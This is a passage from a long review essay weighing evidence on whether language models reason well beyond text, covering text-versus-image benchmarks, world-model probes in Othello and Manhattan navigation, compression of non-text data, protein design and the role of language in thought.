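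The last column shows how often a model chose the same option from both forms. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so Tang and colleagues calculated how much agreement to expect by chance. If a model is right with probability $p_T$ from text and $p_I$ from images, and the two attempts have nothing to do with each other, they agree with probability

$$p_T\,p_I + \frac{(1-p_T)(1-p_I)}{3}.$$

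The first term covers cases where both answers are right. The second covers cases where both are wrong and happen to match, which has a chance of one in three because there are three wrong options. (Tang and colleagues used the same accuracy for both forms, which makes the formula a little simpler.)

For GPT-5, this gives a chance agreement of 0.804 × 0.632 + 0.196 × 0.368 / 3, or about 53%. The highest agreement possible with those accuracies is about 83%. The actual agreement, 63%, is closer to chance than to the maximum, and some of the agreement above chance may come from questions that are easy in both forms. GPT-5 does not seem to convert both forms into the same internal representation and reason from that.

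The gap also depends a lot on the field:

| Field | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, image | Claude Opus 4.1, text | Claude Opus 4.1, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 71.0% | 74.6% | 80.6% | 71.8% |
| Chemistry | 91.0% | 75.8% | 94.5% | 85.1% |
| Music | 80.6% | 34.3% | 58.1% | 34.8% |
| Graphs | 79.1% | 68.4% | 97.4% | 39.4% |

More than half of the models did at least slightly better from pictures of chessboards than from FEN. Sheet music showed the opposite, with both models in the table scoring not far above chance. If models generally depended on text, their results would not differ so much across four fields that all have a standard notation.

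GPT-5 scored 99.9% on the graph problems when given both the matrix and the drawing, far more than with either alone. This is puzzling because the matrices contain the answers, as Claude Opus 4.1's score of 97.4% from them shows. GPT-5 probably misinterpreted one type of question when it had only the matrix, and adding the drawing corrected this.

Tang and colleagues trace the errors to problems with both the text and the image inputs. Tokenizers split SMILES strings into chemically meaningless pieces, such as `ccc`, which stands for three carbon atoms. Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted 7 carbon atoms in a string that contains 11, but counted correctly from the drawing. Models also detect things in pictures that aren't there. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, found four routes through a network that has two because it detected nonexistent connections. Such errors were especially common where a patch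 boundary fell near the crossing of two lines.

The evidence for the tokenizer explanation is mixed. When Tang and colleagues split the FEN strings so that every piece had its own token, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's chess score only changed from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suggest that the better split helped, but that the model wasn't used to it and the two effects cancelled out. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show it. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, changing the resolution of the pictures, removing colour or turning molecules upside down changed scores by at most about three points.

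### The same words as pixels

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the best models in SEAM, came out in August 2025. Comparisons of newer models mostly use the method that Tang and colleagues rejected, printing a written problem as a picture. This is a poor test of spatial understanding, but the picture contains exactly the same words and symbols as the text, so if a model does worse on it, a missing notation can't be the reason.

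Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, published in November, compared three recent models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9% | 93.8% | 82.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0% | 94.2% | 73.9% | 65.6% |
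| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7% | 94.0% | 76.1% | 66.0% |

All three models scored lower when the problems were given as images, by two or three points on the mathematics and four to ten on the science. None of them is as strong as GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may be smaller in the best current models.

Other results from 2026 range from almost no gap to a large one, sometimes for the same model. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 lost 11.7 points when text was given as an image, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 1.6. But *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 lost 1.4 points on a broad test of knowledge and gained 0.7 on school arithmetic. The two papers used different tests and displayed the text differently. *Reading, Not Thinking* also found that changing the font alone could shift a model's accuracy by up to 38 points, and that imitation handwriting lowered it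 most. A single figure for the gap therefore isn't very informative without a description of the images.

Sun and colleagues also tested models on pages from existing documents. On questions about scientific papers, GPT-5.2 was right 77.3% of the time when given images of the pages, but only 51.9% when given the extracted text. The researchers think it did better with images because models see many such documents in training.

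*TokenSwap* (2026) replaces individual words in a question with pictures of what they mean. Models' scores fell by an average of 13.5 points with one picture and about 20 with more than one. Reasoning models' scores fell less. Ambiguity may explain part of the drop, since a photograph of a terrier could stand for "terrier", "dog" or "pet".

### Misreading or poor reasoning

Lau and colleagues separated reading from reasoning by adding a third condition. The model first transcribes the picture, and then solves the problem from its own transcription. The gap between text and image splits into two parts:

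$$\text{text} - \text{image} = (\text{text} - \text{transcription}) + (\text{transcription} - \text{image})$$

The first part of the gap between text and picture scores is what the model loses by misreading, and the second is what it loses by working directly from a picture it can read. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 75.5% on MATH-500 from text, 76.4% from its own transcriptions of the pictures and 70.9% from the pictures themselves. Misreading therefore didn't lower its score (the first part is −0.9 points), but working directly from the pictures lowered it by 5.5 points.

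They also point out that this model had correctly transcribed 133 of the 144 problems it got wrong, or 92%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so most of its mistakes were bound to be among those. It also gets about 122 of the problems wrong when it reads the original text. The results from its own transcriptions are much more convincing.

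Sun and colleagues found that most models skipped the step-by-step working when given an image, which likely explains their lower scores. Their answers were between 8.6 and 85 times shorter than when given text. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of school arithmetic problems from text and 30.7% from images. When it transcribed the images first, it solved 94.8%.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the arithmetic problems when the instructions were inside the picture, but 4.5% when the instructions came as text next to the picture. The arithmetic problem was in the picture both times, so the model's ability to see it can't explain the difference. Lau and colleagues report that answer length doesn't explain the gap in their own tests, so the model leaving out its working is probably not the only cause.

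Both groups narrowed the gap with further training. Sun and colleagues trained a model on pictures of problems paired with solutions it had written from the text versions. Its accuracy from images then matched or exceeded its accuracy from text. Lau and colleagues trained a model on pictures of problems that it had solved from text but not from the pictures. Although these pictures contained only printed text, the training also improved performance on charts and geometric diagrams.

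### Learning chess from pictures

The models in SEAM had probably seen far more chess in text than in pictures, so it is hard to say whether text itself helped them. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) come closer to an equal comparison in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*. They trained several networks on the same million chess puzzles and tested them on 10,000 others. Each network had to find the first move of the solution, which a random legal move matches 5.5% of the time.

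| Network | Input | Form of the answer | Passes through the training puzzles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a language model | FEN | Written move | 1 | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a multimodal model | Picture | Written move | 1 | 42.0% |
| Image diffusion model | Picture | Coloured squares on the board | 1 | 45.5% |
| Video diffusion model | Picture | Coloured squares, then later moves | 1 | 50.5% |
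| DINOv2 with a general output | Picture | One of 4,096 labels | 1 | 21.8% |
| DINOv2 with a general output | Picture | One of 4,096 labels | 8 | 50.0% |
| DINOv2 with a chess output | Picture | Score for every pair of squares | 8 | 78.5% |

A diffusion model produces a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Here it redraws the board with the starting square of its move in blue and the destination in red. DINOv2 is an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. Razlighi and colleagues left it unchanged and trained a second network to choose moves from its output.

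The 78.5% is nearly double the language model's score from FEN, but the two figures aren't comparable. The vision network made eight training passes through the puzzles, while the language model made one. The vision network also had an output designed for chess, which computes each move's score from the network's representations of the starting and destination squares. A general output treats the 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible pairs of squares as unrelated labels, so training on a knight's move from f3 to e5 does little to improve predictions for other moves that start on f3. With the general output and a single pass, the vision network scored only 21.8%, about half the language model's score. The language models also had to answer immediately, without the written reasoning that usually produces their best results.

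The fairest comparison is between the two Qwen models, which are similar in size, had the same training on the same puzzles, and gave their answers in the same notation. One was given positions in FEN and the other was given images of the board, and their scores were about one point apart. If FEN were what makes chess manageable for a language model, the model given FEN should have scored clearly higher.

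The 78.5% is still useful evidence about image encoders. A general encoder not trained on chess preserved enough detail about the board for another network to solve more than three quarters of the puzzles. Shifting the board so its squares no longer lined up with the patches lowered the general version's score by only about two points. Patch boundaries don't seem to matter much for chess, though they may cause trouble in drawings with crossing lines.

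### Changing the convention but keeping the text

A problem can be written entirely as text and still be too hard for a language model. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Beyond Textual Understanding with ChildPlay* (2024), Carvalho, Knap and Pollice drew molecules with keyboard characters and asked GPT models to convert the drawings into SMILES. No model got more than 6.4% right, even though the models could explain SMILES when asked. GPT-4o could make out simple shapes in text, recognising a square, triangle or cross in a grid of zeros and ones up to 97% of the time. The models tested are now old.

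Notation still mattered for some models in 2025. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini did best with FEN, worse with a board laid out in letters, and worst with a board of chess symbols. Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with all three.

Other experiments keep the notation and change the rules behind it. In the best-known one, from 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked models to add numbers in unusual bases. In base ten, 45 + 36 is 81. In base nine, where a column carries over at nine, the answer is 82. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine. It also did much worse at judging whether chess openings were legal once the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. Both versions of each task were in text, so the input format can't explain the drop. Differences in training data could, because people have written far more about base ten and ordinary chess. But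 GPT-4 is more than three years old, and these results are poor evidence about newer models, which can prove new theorems.

Razlighi and colleagues ran a related test on their newly trained models by mirroring the board from left to right. Apart from castling, the rules of chess are the same on a mirrored board, so the best move is the mirror image of the original one. The model that read FEN lost 7.1 points and the one that read images lost 5.5. They also changed single pieces so that a different move became best. The FEN model still chose the original move 66% of the time, and the image model 61%. Both models seem to have relied heavily on familiar patterns, whether the board was given as text or as an image. They were small and answered without reasoning, so the size of the effect may be different in leading models.

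### Notation, image encoders or training

Language models can solve many problems given as images, so the strict claim that they are competent only when the input is text is wrong. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 94% of MATH-500 from pictures, and GPT-5 answered 63% of SEAM's questions from pictures, where guessing would have scored 25%. Most of the models tested still tend to do worse with images than with text, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the field and the font.

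A lack of notation explains little of this gap. Every problem in these experiments can be written as text, and models still score lower when the image contains the same symbols as the text.

Weak image encoders explain more, at least for the models of 2025. GPT-5 did barely better than guessing on sheet music, and several models reported lines in graphs that weren't there. This weakness seems to be shrinking. *VisTIRA* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 6 points lower on mathematics problems when they were given as images, while two small Qwen3-VL models scored only one or two points lower. The paper attributes their smaller drop partly to better encoders. Astra's large improvement over its predecessor at transcribing printed music also suggests that the weakness is shrinking.

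Training best explains the remaining gap between text and images. Models that can read an image correctly often reason about it less carefully than they would about text, and a modest amount of training on images largely fixes this. In chess, equal training on the two forms left almost no difference in performance between them.

The most reliable remedy is to have the model transcribe the picture, which a defender of the input reading could take as evidence that the model still thinks best in text. This is a fair point about the models that need the remedy, but people do something similar. Tang and colleagues mention that a chemist given a SMILES string may sketch the molecule before thinking about it, which doesn't mean that chemists can understand only drawings. The objection is stronger for problems that have no notation, such as judging a wobbling ladder, because the model then has nothing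 to transcribe the picture into.

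## What training on text teaches about things other than text

On the training reading, language models do well only in fields that people have written about extensively. This reading would be weakened if models also learned things that aren't stated in their training text, or got better at handling data that isn't text.

### A board inside a model of Othello moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, such as F4 or C5, and doesn't show which discs are black or white at any point.

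Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network on 20 million such lists of random legal moves. They didn't give it the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it that C4 is next to C5. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. When they removed every game with a certain opening move from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network hadn't simply memorised games.

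To find out whether it kept track of the board, they used probes. After each move, the network's internal state at any one layer is a list of 512 numbers. A probe is a separate small program that learns to predict from this list whether a given square is empty, black or white. If it succeeds on games it hasn't seen, the numbers contain that information. But a powerful probe might work out the board by itself from traces of the moves, so Li and colleagues also ran their probes on an untrained network. These are the error rates at the seventh of eight layers:

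| Network | Probe that only adds up weighted numbers | Probe with an extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.8% | 11.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 22.2% | 1.7% |

The simpler probe failed because it was trained to label each disc as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, which makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves in turn. With those labels, a probe could read the board using only weighted sums.

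A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers until the probe classified one disc as black instead of white, and then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, although the list of moves it had been given was unchanged.

So a network can learn about a board from text that never describes one. This is consistent with the training reading, because the network had 20 million games of Othello to learn from. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, came closer to testing transfer. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves, once starting from random weights and once from weights already trained on ordinary language. If training on English taught something general about tracking a situation, the second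 group should have learned faster, but it mostly learned more slowly. With 2,000 championship games, LLaMA-2 proposed illegal moves 43.1% of the time if it had trained on language and 27.8% if it hadn't. Mistral did better with language training, proposing illegal moves 16.8% of the time compared with 22.1% without it. These models are old and small by current standards, and Othello written as bare tokens looks nothing like English, but the experiment gives little support to the idea that language training helps with everything.

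### Manhattan without a map

A network can also give good answers without an accurate picture of what it is describing. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW E". The networks never saw the street map, which has 4,580 intersections. One trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, and nearly all its turns were legal.

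A model's legal turns are weaker evidence that it has learned a map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 on a grid 1,000 rows tall, where a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues devised a test that compares two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with an accurate map should accept the same onward routes after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1, and one trained on routes that wandered at random scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the second network's directions, it had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

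They also added detours, by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely. The table gives the share of trips that the networks still completed validly:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

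For two years this was a standard example of a model producing fluent text about a world it hasn't understood. In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the inside of the same wandering network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited those numbers to move the taxi, the network usually chose the correct turn for the new location.

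The network failed mainly because it lost track of its position. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, and when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for a wrong one can replace it. This happened mostly on long trips. In training, a typical trip started 9 moves from its destination, whereas the test trips started 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

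The original conclusion is much better supported for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from it. The network did represent the direction of its destination, which is enough to give good directions unless a road is blocked.

Othello shows the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on random games coped when its moves were changed, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. The training data contained far fewer championship games and shortest routes than random ones, which may explain part of the difference. But skilled play and efficient driving also leave out most of what could happen. Human writing probably has a similar gap, since people rarely write down what happens when they do pointless things, such as walking up a ladder backwards. A model could learn from such writing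 what people usually do without learning what would happen if they did something else.

A network can also learn to predict scientific data without learning the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. When they used it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares this to the difference between Kepler, who found the curves that planets follow, and Newton, who explained them.

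Each of these networks learned a single small world from scratch. They show what predicting tokens can and can't produce, but they differ from a language model trained on physics textbooks, which can state Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues also tested some language models of the time on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a unique answer, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 on treating two sets of clues alike when they allowed the same seating arrangements.

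### Compressing pictures and sound

Networks receive Othello games and taxi routes as tokens that people chose to represent them. Photographs and recordings are a harder test of whether training on text helps with anything other than text.

A model that predicts well can also compress, because a program can give short codes to likely symbols and long codes to unlikely ones. With the best possible codes, a sequence takes about

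$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

bits, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to each symbol $x_i$ after seeing the ones before it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that this is the same penalty that pretraining reduces, so learning to predict text is learning to compress it.

Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this on data that wasn't text. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights that had trained mainly on text. They cut photographs into greyscale patches of 2,048 pixels, turned the brightness of each pixel into a text character, and had the model predict the characters in order. They treated recordings of speech in much the same way. Chinchilla produced smaller files than the standard formats for such data:

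| Data | Size with Chinchilla | Size with a standard format |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 43.4% of the original | 58.5% (PNG) |
| Speech | 16.4% of the original | 30.3% (FLAC) |

The model compresses the photographs to about 3.5 bits per pixel, down from 8. This is impractical as a way to store pictures, because the model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes and each test set was one gigabyte. But the result is hard to explain if training on text taught the model only about text.

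This result is much easier to explain by Chinchilla's general skill at spotting patterns than by knowledge of what a dog looks like. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, including a pixel and the one directly above it, which comes a fixed number of characters earlier. A model good at finding regularities in what it has just read can pick this up within a single patch. Small networks trained only on text did badly at the same task, which suggests that this skill comes with scale.

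### Learning to see from text

In 2021 Kevin Lu and colleagues tested whether a model trained on text, GPT-2, could learn to sort small photographs into categories with few changes to its weights. They trained only about 0.1% of the weights, mainly in the layers that connect the network to its input and output, and kept the rest fixed. The model did about as well as a network of the same design with all its weights trained on the photographs.

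In the most informative experiment, from 2025, Junlin Han and colleagues trained language models on different mixtures of text, then attached an image encoder to each and gave them all the same training on pictures. Any differences in how well the models handled pictures therefore had to come from the text. Models trained on more code, mathematics and academic writing were better at reasoning about pictures. The ability to recognise what is in a picture came from a broad range of text, and it depended more than reasoning did on the image encoder and the training on pictures.

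Training on computer code made models better at answering questions about photographs, even though code doesn't describe photographs. This is probably the best evidence against a strict training reading. It also suggests that models learn to reason by training on text and then have to learn to apply that reasoning to pictures, which fits the results on matched text and images.

### Whether text and image models converge

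Models trained on text and models trained on photographs might organise the world in similar ways, because text and photographs both come from the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the "Platonic representation hypothesis". They took about 1,000 pictures with captions, ran the pictures through an image model and the captions through a language model, and compared which items each model placed close together. For example, the models would agree about a harbour and a fishing boat if the image model placed the boat's picture among the ten nearest to the harbour's picture, and the language model placed the boat's caption among the ten nearest to the harbour's caption.

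Better language models agreed more with image models, and more detailed captions increased the agreement. But the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of about 1.6 neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues were unsure whether 0.16 meant strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement.

A defender of the training reading can accept all of this. Somebody looked at each picture before writing its caption, so captions resemble each other partly because the pictures do. The agreement shows that people put a good deal of what they see into words and that models can recover it from those words. It doesn't show whether models learn about things that people see but don't describe.

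### Designing proteins

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, which fold into shapes that determine what they do. Biologists write each of the 20 standard amino acids as a letter, so one of the two chains in human insulin is written `GIVEQCCTSICSLYQLENYCN`. Until recently, the best programs for designing new proteins were specialised. OpenAI trained its earlier protein model, GPT-4b micro, specifically on protein data, as the company describes in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*.

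On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to them. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 bound to a single target, the immune protein IL-17A, and only one bound to TrkA.

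RFdiffusion, a specialised program, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, though partly on other targets. It also designs only the shape and leaves the sequence to another program, so the help GPT-6.2 received doesn't make the comparison unfair to RFdiffusion. In a second laboratory test, GPT-6 models themselves wrote sequences for the parts of small antibodies that bind to a target. Of the 182 designs, 128 (70%) bound, but the models were reworking existing antibodies. In a computer test of building proteins around a required fragment, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's best internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

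This result gives considerable support to the view that language models are general. Whether two proteins stick together is a physical fact, which the laboratory checked, and a model not built for biology came within a factor of two of a specialised program. In the first test, GPT-6.2 handled the geometry and other programs wrote the letters, so the letter notation explains less of the success than one might expect. oaoage also notes that the models are weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, a task that tests whether a system that has mastered the letters also understands the shape.

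The other side can answer that the geometry was also available as text. Biologists store protein structures in files that list each atom's position as numbers, and public databases hold hundreds of thousands of these files. Scientific papers explain which shapes bind and why. People have therefore recorded proteins extensively in a standard notation, as the training-based explanation requires. The model also worked by writing code, which LeCun already accepts that language models do well. oaoage adds that the models may have memorised parts of some computer benchmarks, though this can't explain how newly designed proteins bound in a laboratory.

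The result is strongest as evidence against the narrow view that training only lets a model repeat solutions it has read, because the designs were new and some of them worked. It doesn't show that a model could do the same in a field without structure files.

### Why language might be special

The philosopher Daniel Rothschild thinks text is unusually good to learn from. He argues (2025, *Language and Thought*) that only AI systems trained extensively on language can reason across many different subjects, combining, for example, facts about people's intentions with facts about numbers and falling objects. Systems for driving or recognising faces are impressive, but each works only within its own subject.

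His explanation is that language leaves out nearly everything irrelevant. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits. A 15-second video of the theft, at the quality of a low-quality video call, takes about 12 million bits, most of which record things like the pavement. Predicting what happens next is far easier from the message. Language can also describe almost anything, unlike chess notation, which is just as compact but limited to chess.

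LeCun also stresses that language is compressed, but he thinks the compression works only for those who already understand the world. Rothschild thinks a system can acquire much of that understanding from the compressed language, if it has enough.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) provide evidence for Rothschild's side. They replaced most of the meaningful words in passages with random nonsense, leaving only grammar, numbers and small words. They tested one sports report on the day it appeared, so no model could have trained on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" into "he had 88 receptions for 884 yards", which was almost exactly right. It got the teams wrong, since nothing in the passage identified them. Evidently, more meaning lies in how words relate to each other than Harnad's Chinese dictionary example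 suggests. But Gemini recognised the pattern because it had been trained on thousands of other reports about American football.

Rothschild's example of everyday reasoning is less convincing. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. It answered that the roll would roll towards the lower side and might fall off, which Rothschild calls cogent. But a roll standing on its end would stay where it was, and the answer didn't address how the roll was standing. Someone in the room would have seen that at once. Current models may well do better, but the example shows how a sensible-sounding answer can overlook a detail that the question left out.

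Rothschild says a system with no language training would prove him wrong if it continued videos in a way that showed a grasp of causes, intentions and numbers, or if it learned new games as fast as people do. World Labs' Atlas wouldn't count, because it also trained on text. His argument is weak because nobody has run a fair comparison. Language models' data differs from other systems' data in content as well as format, since people have written down most of what they know. Rothschild concedes that for a language model, learning a language and learning facts are inseparable, so the facts could be what matters.

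In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that words are abstractions that many people worked out over generations. Any child can learn number words, though hardly anyone could invent them alone. People who grow up without these words have trouble with exact quantities, even in a society that counts. A model trained on text learns thousands of such abstractions without having to invent them.

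This account predicts models' strengths and weaknesses rather well. Models should be good where people have found useful words and worse where they haven't. Languages also differ in which things they have words for. Trott mentions in *Language models and the ineffable* that English speakers agree much less on names for smells than on names for things they see, while the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, agree equally well on both. So a gap in one language's vocabulary doesn't show that something can't be put into words.

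Trott also argues that written tests are bad at finding what text leaves out. To test a text-only model, a researcher must put the question and the right answer into words, but a model could, in principle, have learned from text anything that can be put into words.

### Language and thought in the brain

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues argue that people don't need language to reason. If they are right, language is not what makes general reasoning possible. Brain scans show a network of areas that responds when people hear or read sentences. According to Lupyan and colleagues, who summarise the work before disputing its conclusion, this network shows little or no response when people work with numbers, make sense of someone's actions or think about what others believe. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic. Fedorenko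 and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication, and that it reflects human thought rather than producing it.

Lupyan and colleagues reply that finding language and other abilities in separate brain areas in adults doesn't show how those abilities developed. Adults who lose their language usually still understand other people's beliefs. But deaf children who grow up without a sign language have difficulty with this, so language may help people develop the ability even if adults can use it without language. They also cite strokes that damaged both language and supposedly non-verbal reasoning, although a stroke can easily damage two neighbouring areas at once.

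The brain evidence counts against a stronger version of Rothschild's view, in which reasoning about many subjects requires language. Rothschild accepts the finding that language is "not necessary for any tested form of thought", and claims only that it makes some kinds of inference much easier. The evidence also supports LeCun's aim of building intelligence without starting from language, since people and animals show that thought can work that way.

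That people can reason without language is weak evidence that language models can't think, because a network might still learn to reason from language. Lupyan and colleagues point out that language models, like brains, develop specialised internal circuits, for example for making verbs agree with nouns, and that other mechanisms probably handle tasks such as diagnosing a patient. Even if the mechanisms are separate, the model learned both skills from text.

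## Sight, video and physical action

Biologists have a standard file format for protein structures, but there is no agreed notation for the path of one line through a tangle of others, or for how hard to grip a wet glass. If language models are narrow systems for symbols, they should do badly at tasks that depend on this kind of information, and keep doing badly as they get better at mathematics.

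### Visual tasks that children can do

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BabyVision*, collected 388 picture questions modelled on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. They left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. Sixteen adults with university degrees answered every question. These are some of the results, as percentages:

| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
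|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a line to its other end | 89.5 | 13.2 | 31.6 | 8.8 |
| Find the way through a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Count the blocks in a stack | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Find two identical shapes | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| Predict the result of folding paper | 95.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 5.6 |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 19.1 |
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |

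Chen and colleagues gave a 20-question version of the test to 20 children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from the same school. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four questions, so the comparison with children is much rougher than the one with adults.

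The models did best on patterns that follow a rule someone could state, such as a shape that turns by the same angle each time, and worst on tracing, matching and counting. This is roughly what the reasoning reading predicts.

Chen and colleagues think models fail because they turn shapes into words and lose the details. In one question, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. A person follows the cup's line by eye, but Gemini described it as curving down around the outside of the maze, switched to another line at a crossing, and put the cup in the wrong bin.

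If models failed visual questions only because they had to answer in words, models that draw their answers should do better. Chen and colleagues gave adapted questions to three image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved any of the mazes. This result doesn't support the explanation, but it doesn't refute it either, because image generators may be weaker at reasoning in general.

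### Newer scores, and why zooming in helps

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published newer BabyVision scores in the model card for *Kimi K3*. Claude Fable 5 scored 90.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 88.9% and Kimi K3 85.7%, compared with 94.1% for adults. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.2%, while Opus 4.5 scored 14.2% in Chen and colleagues' tests.

The newer models could write and run Python programs on the pictures, so part of the improvement comes from the tool. On ZeroBench, a set of very hard picture questions, Fable 5 solved 23% without Python and 46% with it, given five attempts at each question. The newer models would probably also score lower on BabyVision without Python, though it is hard to say by how much.

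Cropping and enlarging a picture helps a model interpret it, even though this adds no information. *ResVision* (2026) explains why with a photograph of a shoe that has four white stripes, which together span 63 pixels. The image encoder of Qwen3.8, the model studied in most detail, turns each square of 32 by 32 pixels into one token, so the pattern falls into two tokens, with about two stripes in each. The model counted three stripes. After the photograph was enlarged fourfold, the stripes covered eight tokens, and the model counted four.

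To find the limit, the researchers trained simple programs to reconstruct pictures from the encoder's tokens. The programs recovered less than half of the variation once a pattern repeated more than 0.77 times per token, or about once every 42 pixels. The shoe's stripes repeat 2.03 times per token. Enlarging the picture by a factor $s$ divides this number by $s$, so the stripes come within the limit when

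$$\frac{2.03}{s} \le 0.77, \quad \text{or} \quad s \ge 2.6.$$

In a second experiment, the failure came after the encoder. The researchers drew between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A simple program could read the right number from the tokens every time, so the information had reached the language model. The model was right at least 93% of the time with fewer than ten shapes, 26.7% of the time with ten, and never with more than ten. As it counted, its attention moved by roughly one token per number, so it seems to have had trouble when several shapes shared a token.

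These limits come from a particular design and explain only some of the mistakes. Choosing a better size for each picture raised four models' average scores on 29 visual tests by 0.7 to 2.7 points.

Scores on other tests have also risen quickly from a low start. On a test of reading specialised charts, such as survival curves and contour maps, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45%, GPT-6 Astra 71% and Gemini 4 Argon 71.6%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page. But on PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of basic perception, none of the five models on the Kimi K3 card reached 60%.

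The prediction that language models would fail at basic visual tasks was right in January 2026 but looked much weaker by July. The newer models solved the pictures partly by writing Python code, and defenders of the narrowness argument can point to this in reply. But they would be conceding a lot, because tracing a line through a tangle was supposed to be a problem that symbols couldn't capture.

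### Video

Language models can answer most questions about long videos. On Video-MME, a test with videos up to an hour long, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 89.5% and Kimi K3 scored 90.0%, according to the Kimi K3 model card. Both models also received the subtitles, so some of the information came as text.

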